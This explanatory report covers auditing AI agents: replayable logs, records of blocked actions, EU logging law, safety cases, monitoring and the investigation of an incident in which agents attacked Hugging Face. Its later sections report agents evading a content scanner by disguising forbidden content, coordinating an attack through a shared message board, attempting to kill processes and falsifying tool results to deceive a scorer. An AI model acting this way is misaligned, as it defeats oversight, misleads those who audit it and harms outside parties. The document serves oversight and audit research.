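| Can someone repeat the case? | Only with text kept elsewhere | Yes, with access to the system |
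| What it can't reveal | Requests that nobody logged | Behaviour outside the tests |

Sabey's record is better for finding out why a system refused, and invented test data can be published in full without exposing a customer. But an auditor investigating the disputed email needs the company's real log, because successful tests don't show that the filter blocked that particular draft.

An auditor could combine the two approaches by sending test requests through the live system and then looking for them in its log. If the recorder randomly loses 5% of requests, the chance that 50 test requests all appear is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. With 100 test requests, it falls to about 0.6%. This is a good way to find accidental gaps, but it is less useful against a company that deletes only its most embarrassing refusals or can recognise the tests.

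### Comparing the log with an independent record

A second log can expose events missing from the first, as in Khatchadourian's deletion tests, but someone other than the company must write it if it is to reveal the company's own omissions. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes a hypothetical firm that claims a person approves every external email. The auditor compares three records for March: the agent's log, the log of the server that grants permissions, and the delivery log of the mail gateway that every external email must pass through.

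For one email, all three records agree. For a second, the agent's log shows an approval in the agent's own chat window, but the permission server has no matching grant. That email disproves the claim if the server's log is complete for the period. For a third, the server's log was lost when the firm moved its storage, so the auditor can't tell whether that email complied. Supporting the claim would require evidence that the records cover every email and that every email complied. The agent's log is signed and hash-chained throughout, but that doesn't change any of the three results.

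Zhao recommends checking the agent's log and the delivery log against each other. An email that appears only in the delivery log points to an omission from the agent's log. An email that appears only in the agent's log may have been made up, or its delivery may have failed.

The mail gateway's delivery log can be used to check records of emails that went out, but a blocked draft never reaches the gateway, so the delivery log won't reveal whether the company has deleted a refusal from its own log. An independent party therefore needs to record requests before the system decides whether to block them, as well as deliveries afterward. Suppose an outside party counts 1,000 requests to send an email and the gateway delivers 955. A complete log accounts for the other 45 as 40 refusals and 5 errors. If the company deletes a refusal together with its attempt, its own log still balances at 999, but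 the outside count is 1,000. If the outside party also keeps a hash of each request, the auditor can tell which one is missing from the company's log, and the outside party doesn't have to store customers' emails.

Emirdag assigns part of this job to an evidence custodian, a transparency service with no financial or operational interest in the agent. Every record has a sequence number, and the custodian must reject a record if the number before it is missing. Emirdag argues that a gap would reveal suppression even if someone had compromised the software that captures events. But compromised software could drop a refusal before numbering the remaining events, which would leave no gap. Emirdag also concedes that a company and its custodian could falsify the record together.

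### What trusted hardware adds

Trusted hardware can provide evidence that a gate ran, even when the company controls the computer. A trusted execution environment runs a program in an isolated area and produces a signed statement that identifies the program by its hash. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) used one to run an agent's safety check. Their signed statement also contains a hash of the user's input and the agent's response, so anyone who has both can confirm that they belong to that run. In tests, changing the safety check's code, the statement or the response made verification fail every time.

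The protected version took 25% to 38% longer to generate and check responses, and creating each statement took another 98 milliseconds. It also needed a larger computer, which cost about 18 times as much per hour as a typical one for this kind of agent.

The statement mainly helps an auditor with attribution, because it identifies the exact code of the gate. But one check in the experiment sent text to Llama Guard 3, a safety model run on an outside service, and the statement could show only that the program called that service, not which model answered. The gate may also be wrong. Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of the unsafe examples in this test, and Jin and colleagues warn against presenting their method as proof of safety.

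Trusted hardware doesn't guarantee a complete log either. The company could withhold a signed refusal, switch the machine off or run a second copy of the agent outside the protected area. The mail server could stop a second copy from sending emails by accepting only messages with a valid statement from the hardware. But blocked drafts are never sent, so the server can't check them.

A counter inside the protected area would make a withheld refusal easier to notice. *Right to History* describes earlier work in which Chun and colleagues built an append-only log into the trusted part of a computer, with about 4% overhead in a system of replicated servers. If the gate used such a log to number every decision in its signed statements, an auditor who received numbers 16 and 18 would know that the company was withholding number 17. The company could still hide the most recent refusal until the gate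 made another decision, so the auditor should end the inspection by sending a test request and checking its number.

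## What laws and standards require to be logged, explained and deleted

The EU's AI Act requires logs from AI systems it classifies as high-risk, but its logging rules don't mention blocked actions or replay. This duty to log does not imply a duty to make runs replayable, because a company can log time-stamped events without saving any model responses.

Many agents have no logging duty under the Act. Emirdag notes that Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance. An agent that drafts customer emails is probably not high-risk, but the same agent would be if it scored loan applicants.

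### What the AI Act requires in a log

*Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The events must be relevant to at least one of three purposes: identifying situations in which the system may become dangerous or undergo a substantial modification, monitoring the system once it is on the market, and helping the deployer (the organisation using it) monitor its operation.

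A blocked action could fall under the first of these purposes. If a mail filter stopped 40 attempts by an agent to disclose customer data in one week, those attempts would be relevant to whether the agent was dangerous. But a company could argue that a blocked email harms nobody and log only the emails that went out. The European Commission's guidelines on applying Article 12 could settle whether companies must log blocked actions.

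The Act lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. These logs must contain the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The last item makes a human decision attributable. The logs don't have to contain the input data from a search that found no match.

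Article 19 of the Act covers how long providers, the companies that develop these systems, must keep the logs. The European Commission's *Article 26* contains the equivalent rule for deployers, who must keep logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other law, especially data-protection law, provides otherwise. The duty covers only logs under the deployer's control, which might not include a conversation that the model provider compacted.

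Six months is too short for many disputes. A company that deleted its logs as soon as the law allowed could not investigate a complaint that arrived in the eighth month. Financial institutions must keep the logs with their other regulatory documents, which may mean keeping them much longer. Emirdag lists five years under the EU's rules for investment firms, and three or six years under a US rule for brokers.

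*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that ordinary logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors do not satisfy Article 12 when people and AI systems work together. Many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight, which such logs can miss. For example, an employee might approve an email without knowing about an earlier block. This interpretation of the law is not binding on companies.

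### When the duties begin

The European Union postponed these duties in a 2026 amending law known as the Omnibus. The table shows when they now begin.

| High-risk system | Start of the logging duties |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems linked to regulated products under Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already on the market before the relevant date | Only if their design changes significantly afterwards |
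| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The exemption for older systems may still cover an agent after its model is replaced. When a provider retires a model, a company using it has to move its agent to another model, and the amended article does not specify whether this counts as a significant change in design. If it doesn't, an agent that went into service in November 2027 could run for years without any logging duty under the Act.

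The Omnibus left the text of Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) unchanged, but it allows the Commission to limit some duties, including those in Articles 12 and 19, for systems linked to products. The Commission can do this only where other EU law already gives equal or better protection, and it must specify the limits by 2 August 2027. Machinery now has a separate procedure, under which the Commission will write the relevant AI requirements, including those on logging, into the machinery rules.

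### The unfinished logging standards

Technical standards are meant to supply the detail that Article 12 leaves out. ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, covers common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events, and is designed for use with a risk management system. National standards bodies voted on a draft between November 2025 and February 2026. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that the standard had reached the final-draft stage, and it was still listed at that stage in September.

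A European standard, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*, is at an earlier stage. It went out for public comment in May 2026, and publication is planned for 30 May 2027, about six months before the first logging duties begin. The EU has not yet recognised it as a harmonised standard, so companies that follow it cannot yet presume they comply with the law.

The public summaries of both drafts mention neither blocked actions nor replay. The full texts may cover them, so a company designing a recorder should read the drafts themselves.

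### Guidance on rejected plans

The 2026 Singapore Consensus is more specific about agents, but it is a non-binding scientific document. In the companion report, Bengio and colleagues define auditability as the principle that authorised people must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, during a run and afterwards. They advise developers to log inputs, tool calls, parameters, outputs and outcomes, as well as how the agent divided up its goal, which plans it rejected and how retrieved information influenced its decisions.

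A rejected plan is different from a blocked action. If the agent considered phoning the customer and then decided to write instead, it rejected a plan, and no gate stopped it. The filter's refusal of the first draft was a blocked action, which would presumably appear among the outcomes of tool calls, although the guidance doesn't list refusals separately.

Rejected plans could still help an auditor understand a block. If, after the first refusal, the agent considered removing the account number but decided to spell it out in words instead, a record of that choice would be much better evidence of evasion than the two drafts alone. But a reasoning trace is no more reliable than a model's stated reason for refusing, and providers of hosted models may withhold the trace.

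Under the guidance, deployers are responsible for protecting logs and making tampering detectable. When several agents work together, whoever runs the software that coordinates them must keep the agents' records consistent. Bengio and colleagues also cite Google's warning that logs can become a target because they contain users' inputs and sensitive details of tool calls. A record of blocked emails is particularly attractive to a thief because it collects the messages that a filter found to contain private data.

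### Rules from other fields

Some older rules are more demanding than the AI Act about explaining a refusal. The table compares three of them.

| Rule | Which refusal or intervention it covers | What becomes attributable | Must a run be replayable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US credit rules | A lender refuses credit | The factors behind the decision | No |
| Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act | An online service removes or restricts a user's content | The law or contract term behind the decision, and any use of automated tools | No |
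| UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping | The car reduces or suppresses the driver's input | Whether the car or the driver was in control | No |

*Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) explains how US credit rules apply to agents. A lender's reasons for refusing credit must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored by a creditor". A plausible explanation is not enough if other factors determined the decision. If an attacker hid an instruction in an applicant's document and it changed the outcome, the lender's notice could be legally inaccurate even though the lender didn't know about the attack.

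In 2023, the US consumer finance regulator said in guidance that lenders using AI could not tick reasons on a sample form unless those reasons were accurate. It withdrew the guidance in May 2025. Guda and colleagues point out that the underlying requirement is in the regulation itself and that the 2026 amendments did not change it.

They also describe an agent system that checked the identities of applicants for a consumer credit product. It handled about four in five cases on the same day, while manual processing had taken several days. The system logged its tool calls, but auditors could not trace them to individual applicants' cases. It also used an outdated policy, so it kept asking customers for checks they no longer needed. The log needed two simple extra fields, a case identifier on every event and the version of the policy applied.

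When several agents contribute to one decision, tracing its cause requires a record of the messages between them as well as of each model call. One agent may retrieve a document, another draw a conclusion from it, and a third refuse an application. Guda and colleagues found that they had to record these messages to work out which document had led to the refusal. This evidence comes from one system, described by people who worked on it, but the same need is likely to arise wherever agents share a decision.

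The Digital Services Act requires an online service that removes a post to explain the removal to the affected user, not to an auditor. The service must state the facts it relied on, the law or contract term that the post broke, and whether it used automated tools to find the post or make the decision. This lets the user challenge the rule behind the removal. The service doesn't have to name the classifier, its version or the employee responsible, so an auditor would need internal records to find out which component applied the rule.

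UN Regulation 157 comes closest to requiring a record of blocked actions. The car's recorder must log when the automated system switches on or off, when it asks the driver to take over, and when it reduces or suppresses the driver's input. Each entry contains the time and, where appropriate, the reason. The entries can show whether the driver or the system was in control just before a crash, but they don't contain the camera and radar data that investigators would need to run the driving software again.

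### Audits and proof drills

A law can also require an audit without specifying which records the auditor should receive. A limited search did not show whether Illinois SB 315, one of the new US state laws on AI audits, lists them. Auditors should check early which records the law covers, because the right to an audit is of little use if the company has already deleted the records of the relevant run.

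The Regulatory Review's *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills* proposes drills to test whether a company's records are usable. In a proof drill, the company must reconstruct one real case within a fixed time, using only its records. The time limit would depend on the risk, and the article suggests 72 hours as a starting point for some kinds of work. A supervisor could request a drill during a routine examination or after a complaint.

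The case file must contain four things. For the email example, they would be:

- a timeline with the task, the drafts, the employee's changes and the final email
- the versions of the model, instructions and settings in use that day, with approvals for any major changes
- the customer record and other information that shaped the email, and where each came from
- the person responsible, the checks that took place and any changes made afterwards

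The refusal of the first draft should appear among the checks, though the proposal doesn't explicitly require records of blocked actions. It doesn't require replay either, so a company could pass with a clear file even if nobody could run the agent again. If the company can't produce the file in time, the supervisor should treat this as a weakness to fix and retest, not as proof of wrongdoing.

A drill's result depends heavily on who chooses the case. The company can pick a case with good records, and a supervisor who picks from the company's log will miss any case the company never logged. Starting from a customer's complaint avoids both problems. A single drill is also weak evidence about the whole system. If one case in ten can't be reconstructed, the company has a 90% chance of passing one random drill but a 12% chance of passing 20 in a row.

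The proposal is one technology manager's personal view, and the article reports no trial of it. But it is cheap enough to try, and a company can run the drills on itself before a supervisor runs them.

### When the law requires deletion

A record detailed enough for replay usually contains personal data. The log of the blocked email includes the customer's name, account number and messages. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company may keep personal data only as long as it needs them for its stated purpose, and people can ask it to erase their data.

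The right to erasure has exceptions, including for data that a company must keep by law or needs for a legal claim. If the agent is high-risk, the company might rely on the AI Act's requirement to keep logs for at least six months, but that requirement doesn't automatically override an erasure request, because it applies only unless data-protection law provides otherwise. If the agent isn't high-risk, the requirement doesn't apply, though the company may still be able to keep the disputed email to defend itself against the customer's complaint.

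The AI Act sometimes requires the deletion of data that could matter in an audit. Police who use facial recognition to search recordings for a suspect generally need authorisation from a judge or another authority, though they may request it shortly after starting. According to the European Commission, if the authority refuses, the police must stop immediately and delete the personal data linked to that use. They must still document the use in the police file. An auditor can therefore learn that the search took place but can't repeat it with the same data.

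Tests for bias may also become impossible to repeat. Under strict conditions, the European Union lets providers use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to find and correct bias. They must delete the data when they have corrected the bias or when the retention period ends, whichever comes first. They also may not give other parties access to the data, which seems to prevent an outside auditor from rerunning the test even before the data are deleted.

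From 2 December 2026, the EU bans AI systems that can foreseeably produce sexual images of real people without their consent, unless the provider has reasonable safeguards to prevent this and to correct misuse. Records of refusals could help a provider show that its safeguards work. But keeping every prompt and image behind those refusals would create a collection of abusive material, some of which may be illegal to possess. Kamimura's rule of storing only hashes of prompts is meant to avoid this.

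### What redaction and destroyed keys do to replay

Redaction removes the sensitive part of a record and keeps the rest. In Emirdag's format, the company redacts a field before signing the record and adds a redaction receipt with the field's location, a hash of the original value, the policy that required the redaction and the time. The signature and hash chain cover the redacted version, so they remain valid. An auditor who obtains the original value from another source can check it against the hash.

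The format is less suitable for erasure requests. Its log is append-only, so nobody can remove a record once the outside custodian has accepted it, and Emirdag leaves erasure to the custodian. If the original value was short, someone could also guess it and check the guess against the hash in the receipt. A company should therefore keep personal data out of the permanent log.

One way to do this is to encrypt the text and include only the encrypted version in the hash chain. To erase the text, the company destroys the key. The encrypted version stays in place, so the chain can still be verified, but nobody can read the contents. This works only if the company destroys every copy of the key and has no readable copy of the text in a backup or an employee's mailbox. The company should get legal advice on whether destroying the key counts as erasure.

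The table shows how each method affects replay of the first email draft, which the filter blocked because it contained an eight-digit account number. It assumes that the company redacted or encrypted the text before signing the log.

| What remains of the text | Can the auditor check the log for tampering? | What happens if the filter runs again? | Does playback of the run work? |
|---|---|---|---|
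| The full text | Yes | It blocks the draft | Yes |
| Asterisks in place of the number | Yes | It finds no number and allows the draft | No, it diverges at the filter, if not earlier |
| The same made-up number in every record | Yes | It blocks the draft | Yes, if the recorder also uses that number to match requests |
| Encrypted text without a key | Yes | It can't run | No, it stops at the first unreadable event |

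Replacing an account number with asterisks is the most misleading option, because the filter still runs normally but gives the wrong answer. An auditor who didn't know about the redaction might conclude that someone had made up the original block. A consistent fake number avoids this if it passes any test the filter uses to recognise account numbers. But the text no longer exactly matches what the model wrote, so checking it against the model's scores becomes less reliable.

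If a company uses one key for a run involving 50 customers, an erasure request from one of them makes the whole run unreadable. Using a separate key for each customer keeps the other 49 customers' data readable. Playback will still stop when it reaches the erased data, but the auditor can examine the other events and rerun individual filter decisions about the remaining customers.

A company can limit the loss by keeping parts of a record for different periods. It could delete the drafts after a year but keep the filter's version, the rule, the decision and the time for five years. An auditor could still find out what blocked the email, though not whether the filter was right. The remaining fields may also contain personal data, such as the name of the employee responsible for the rule, so they need a retention limit too.

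If the law allows, the company should suspend deletion for a run as soon as it receives a complaint about that run. When it deletes something, it should log the deletion, the reason and the person who authorised it. Otherwise a later auditor can't tell whether the company erased the text lawfully, lost it by accident or never recorded it.

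## Use in safety cases and incident investigations

A company can keep every record the law requires and still have little evidence that its safeguards work. Writing a safety case exposes this problem because the author has to explain what each record is evidence for. The case needs a claim about the system, evidence, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim.

### A small safety case for a payment gate

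Suppose the company in the email example also has an agent that pays suppliers' invoices. Before any money moves, a payment gate checks the supplier, the amount and an employee's signed approval. The company claims that the gate stops unauthorised transfers.

This claim is too vague to test, because "stops" could mean always or usually, and "unauthorised" could cover several kinds of fraud. A better version is that the gate, under version 12 of the rules, lets through fewer than one in 1,000 of the transfers that no authorised employee approved. The table breaks this down into smaller claims.

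| Smaller claim | Why the case needs it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Every transfer goes through the gate | The gate can't stop a payment it never receives | Bank statements matched with the gate's permits |
| The rules identify unauthorised transfers | A gate can apply a bad rule perfectly | Tests with transfers that people have already judged |
| The gate follows its rules | Faulty software may ignore a good rule | Replay of recorded decisions |
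| The gate fires in real use | Somebody may have switched it off | Attributed blocks from the live system |
| The gate misses fewer than one in 1,000 | None of the other claims gives a rate | Test attacks, and independent checks of permitted transfers |

If the company replays 10,000 decisions and gets the same result every time, it has good evidence that the gate follows its rules. But if the rule checks a supplier's name and not the account number, a forged invoice could direct an approved payment to a thief's account, and replaying the decision would produce the same approval.

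Attributed blocks are evidence that the gate blocks actions, but they don't show how many it should have blocked and missed. Suppose the log contains 40 blocked transfers for the year. The company could not credit the gate with all 40 if the log attributed 35 of them to the bank. Even if the gate correctly blocked all 40, it may have caught every unauthorised transfer or only 40 out of 400. In the second case, the log would show the other 360 as ordinary permitted transfers.

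Neither deterministic replay nor the record of blocked actions shows how many transfers were permitted by mistake, so someone has to check the permitted transfers against another source, such as the suppliers' own account details. If 360 of 50,000 permits were mistakes, a random sample of 500 would have about a 97% chance of including at least one, though the person checking the sample would still have to recognise it.

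### What 3,000 tests without a failure establish

The company can also measure the miss rate by deliberately sending unauthorised transfers to a test copy of the gate. If the gate misses each one with probability p, the chance that it stops all n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 3,000 tests, this gives 0.0998%, or about one in 1,000. Dividing 3 by the number of tests gives nearly the same answer.

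| Tests, all of them stopped | 95% upper limit on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 40 | 7.2% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

If the true miss rate were above 0.1%, 3,000 tests would produce no misses less than 5% of the time. A single miss would raise the upper limit on the miss rate to about 0.16%. Whether 0.1% is good enough depends on the number of attacks. With 200 attacks a year, it means at most one miss every five years on average, but with 200,000 it means up to 200 a year.

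This calculation assumes that the tests are independent, that they resemble the attempts the gate will face in use, and that the company notices every miss. Logged agent actions rarely meet these conditions.

Most logged actions are authorised, so they don't test whether the gate blocks unauthorised ones. If only six of 3,000 logged transfers were unauthorised, the number of trials is six. If the gate blocked all six, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is 39%.

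Attempts by the same agent are also often similar. If the 3,000 attempts came from 30 runs and every attempt within a run was bound to have the same result, the company would have only 30 independent trials and a limit of 9.5%. Separate agents can be just as dependent on each other. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how hundreds of agents changed course after one of them posted a working method on a shared message board. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack joined in, so a calculation that treated them as 533 independent trials would be badly wrong.

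The same incident shows how much the choice of cases matters. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. A test that used only solvable tasks would have revealed much less of this behaviour. Similarly, an agent that has no permitted way to pay an overdue invoice may behave very differently from one with routine payments to make.

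The company can count only the misses it notices. If it notices half of the gate's misses, 3,000 attempts without a known miss give an upper limit on the miss rate of about 0.2%, not 0.1%. The company also can't combine tests from before and after a change to the gate unless it has an argument that the change did not affect the miss rate.

### What safety-case authors ask of evidence

Britain introduced formal safety cases in its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl and colleagues, 2024) helped bring the idea to the most capable general-purpose AI models, proposing that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. Feakins and colleagues note that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both included safety cases in their safety frameworks.

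Feakins and colleagues argue that AI developers have adopted the term "safety case" without enough of the method behind it. In other industries, engineers start a safety case at the beginning of development and keep it up to date until they retire the system. Safety cases for AI models tend to be written after development and to rely on tests that found no dangerous behaviour. An aircraft is safe to fly because engineers reduced risks throughout its design, and test flights without crashes are only part of the evidence.

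They also object to safety cases that don't explain how the evidence supports the claim. One published framework places evidence directly under the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack. In the payment example, this would mean listing the 40 blocks under the claim that the gate stops unauthorised transfers, without explaining how many such transfers it might have missed. A case like this can become what safety engineers call "paper safety", a document that only confirms a decision somebody has already made.

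Some AI safety researchers doubt the value of safety cases. Greenblatt, whom Feakins and colleagues cite, argues that they encourage poor reasoning and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case does collect evidence about risks throughout development. This is a fair answer in principle, but it depends on the people writing the safety case looking for evidence against their claim as well as for it.

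The criticism of late testing is persuasive for the payment gate. Giving only the gate the bank password is better evidence that every transfer goes through it than a month of logs without a bypass. It is less clear how far design evidence can work for a language model, because developers can't point to a part of the design that rules out deception. They will probably have to rely more on tests and monitoring than aircraft engineers do.

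At AAAI-26, a large AI conference, Xiaofei Zhao, in *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, proposed automating part of this work. Zhao argues that certification by hand, which can take years, cannot keep up with companies that release new models weekly. In the proposed framework, software turns each test result into an assertion with six fields. An assertion for the payment gate might look like this:

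| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Property | Missed unauthorised transfers |
| Description | The share of unauthorised transfers that the gate permits |
| Metric | 95% upper limit from test attacks |
| Value | 0.1% |
| Evidence | A hash of the gate's software, and a link to the test log |
| Context | Supplier payments, rules version 12 |

Before a release, the framework compares all the assertions with a policy and either allows or blocks deployment. The hash ties each result to one build, so the company can't reuse a result for different software without detection. If the framework blocked a release, the failed assertion would show the reason, which would make the block attributable.

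Combining assertions is harder. In Zhao's example, two models with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6 vote on answers, and the group gets the lower score, 0.6. Zhao calls this rule conservative, but whether it is depends on how the parts work together. If a system is right only when both parts are right, and they fail on different cases, its score could be as low as 0.4.

None of these three works appears to require deterministic replay or attributed records of blocked actions. Both could be used as evidence under all three, and Zhao's assertions could link to either. A company that wants to use them in a safety case therefore has to argue for their relevance itself.

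### Monitoring whole runs

OpenAI changed how it monitors agents twice in the summer of 2026. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 20 July, describes an internal model that can work on its own for very long periods. OpenAI had paused access to the model after it repeatedly worked around restrictions. In one case, after a scanner blocked an action, the model disguised the forbidden content so that the scanner would not recognise it. OpenAI concluded that checking actions one at a time was not enough, and added a monitor that examines the whole trajectory and can pause the session and alert the user.

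To test the monitor, OpenAI "replayed" a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. This was re-execution, since the model ran again with the new safeguards. The company warns in a footnote that the model may not repeat its misbehaviour, because of randomness and because OpenAI's reconstruction of each environment was imperfect. A run without misbehaviour could therefore mean that the safeguards worked or that the model happened to behave well this time.

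OpenAI reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions and that all the ones they missed were of low severity. It does not give the number of actions, so outsiders cannot calculate an upper limit on the miss rate. If the safeguards had caught all of 20 serious actions, for example, that limit would still be 14%.

One of the missed actions also shows why a record should keep the attempt separate from its outcome. The model issued a command that would have tried to kill every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out before it ran. OpenAI counted this as low severity, although no safeguard had prevented the damage. An auditor would want the log to show that the model attempted something dangerous and that only a timeout stopped it.

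OpenAI also said it had observed no serious circumvention of safeguards since it restored access several weeks earlier. That statement covered only one limited deployment, and the attack on Hugging Face had taken place the week before in evaluations outside it.

On 18 August, OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its monitoring had not covered every training run and every use of models with tools. It had focused on the work it considered riskiest. Under the new system, simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events.

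OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a concern. For a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The system covers all training by trial and error and all evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It also covers all tool use by Astra, which was still in development at the time.

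OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models, though this varies widely. A training run that uses 1,000 GPU-hours to generate text would need about 200 more for monitoring.

Each time a monitor pauses a run, it creates a suppression event. OpenAI doesn't say in either post whether it records the monitor's version, the rule and the person who decided to stop or continue. It also doesn't promise that anyone can replay these decisions. But OpenAI does commit in the August post to gathering stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, which is closer to what Feakins and colleagues ask for than a single set of tests before release.

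Other developers have made related commitments. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) quotes a promise to write an "affirmative case" that identifies the main risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explains how the developer has reduced them. It also quotes Google DeepMind's plan to have its governance bodies review its response when a model reaches an alert threshold. Neither passage mentions replay or records of blocked actions.

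Records of past training can reveal mistakes that nobody noticed at the time. OpenAI built a tool to find cases in which the models that scored its training runs could read the trained model's private reasoning. This matters because a model might learn to keep bad intentions out of its reasoning if that reasoning can affect its reward. When OpenAI scanned past runs, it found that scoring models had accidentally been able to read this reasoning during the training of several released models. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that reviewed OpenAI's analysis, notes that Anthropic had made a similar mistake in 8% of training episodes for three of its models.

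OpenAI compared scores from graders that could see the reasoning with scores from graders that couldn't, and found no clear difference. Redwood Research mostly agreed that the harm was probably small, but noted that graders that couldn't see the reasoning might disagree with each other 3% of the time merely because their instructions differed slightly. In that case, the comparison couldn't reveal an effect of 1%. The first draft left out facts that the reviewers needed, and OpenAI added the most important ones at their request.

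### Who held the records of the Hugging Face attack

The July attack was a severe test of record-keeping because no single organisation had the whole story. The table shows the main records.

| Record | Who had it | What it contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Security alerts | OpenAI | Signs of unusual activity on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July |
| About 1,300 agent transcripts | OpenAI | The agents' actions and written reasoning |
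| A copy of the agents' message board | OpenAI | More than 70,000 messages and files |
| Logs from a code sandbox | Hugging Face | About 17,600 actions by the attacking agents |
| Files from an outside storage account | OpenAI | Stolen credentials that connected the two companies' investigations |

Hugging Face noticed the attack first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits AI-assisted detection and says that the company brought in outside forensic specialists. The company's later timeline, quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, groups the recovered actions into about 6,280 clusters over four and a half days. Hugging Face could reconstruct these steps without knowing who was behind them.

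OpenAI had the rest of the evidence but did not connect it with the attack until 20 July, a week after the attack ended, when its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the files in the outside storage account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response. Hugging Face had also found the same storage account and the address of an OpenAI server.

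OpenAI had received warnings well before the attack. On 27 June, its staff traced an alert to an ExploitGym evaluation and found agents using a software store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to be stopped. After another alert on 5 July, OpenAI took the software store offline and preserved its storage. But OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of the message board. The failure was in how people interpreted and passed on the records they already had.

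Attribution was also difficult. Many agents used the same credential for the software store, so its access records presumably could not distinguish agents by account. METR's investigators had to match messages on the board with the transcripts of the agents that wrote them.

A blocked action is hard to interpret if the record doesn't attribute it, as an entry in OpenAI's published timeline shows. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses returned "HTTP 400", a general code for a bad request. Restrictions that OpenAI had just introduced may have caused the refusals, or the requests may have been faulty. The entry doesn't identify the agent that made the requests or the rule, if any, that blocked them. OpenAI's internal logs may contain more detail, but a reader of the timeline can't tell whether the refusals were a warning of the outside connection that succeeded about 35 hours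 later.

OpenAI ran these evaluations without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests, to measure what the models could do. This is a reasonable way to test capabilities, but the logs contain no refusals by those classifiers. A safety case for the public product could not use these runs as evidence of how often the classifiers fire.

### What investigators reconstructed

Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They were not paid but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI published its own 37-page report on the same day as their 91-page one, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Experts cited in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) put the computing cost of OpenAI's investigation at $4 million to $15 million.

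METR first received about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the limitations of this set, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the main message board, including some from the first set. The change affects any estimate of how many agents took part, because a set chosen for signs of an attack would tend to leave out agents that found the board but did not join in. From the larger set, METR estimated that about 700 of some 1,200 agents participated.

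At least one agent refused, and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, the version of the report posted on the forum LessWrong, quotes its reasoning that the activity was malicious. In this suppression event, the model itself stopped the action, and the transcript contained evidence of why. A log of tool calls alone might have shown only that the agent did something else.

The transcripts contained approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. METR estimated the action times and checked its method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 tool calls. Its hour-by-hour account of the attack is therefore a reconstruction and may contain small errors throughout.

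METR checked for missing records by choosing 100 messages at random from the board and looking in its transcripts for the action that wrote each one. It concluded that the transcripts contained a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. With a sample of 100, the margin of error is about six percentage points. Many of the gaps came from resets that returned an agent to an earlier state and erased its recent activity from the transcript. Messages it had already posted stayed on the board, so comparing the two records could show what the transcript had lost.

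### What stayed uncertain

Some agents falsified parts of their own records to hide cheating from an automated scorer that they believed would read their transcripts. METR found false tool results in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. In one, the agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the recorded result was "SPOOFTEST". All the examples METR found were small and easy to spot, but its search missed some known cases, and more skilful falsification would have been harder to find.

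OpenAI states that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. METR found altered results in the transcripts it received from OpenAI. Both statements may be true if OpenAI means that nobody edited the logs after the system wrote them, since a log can accurately store a false result. But OpenAI's wording could lead readers to believe that the transcripts were reliable throughout, which METR's evidence contradicts.

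Playing back that transcript would return "SPOOFTEST" again and report no problem, but running the recorded command in a clean environment would print "REAL" and show that the entry was false.

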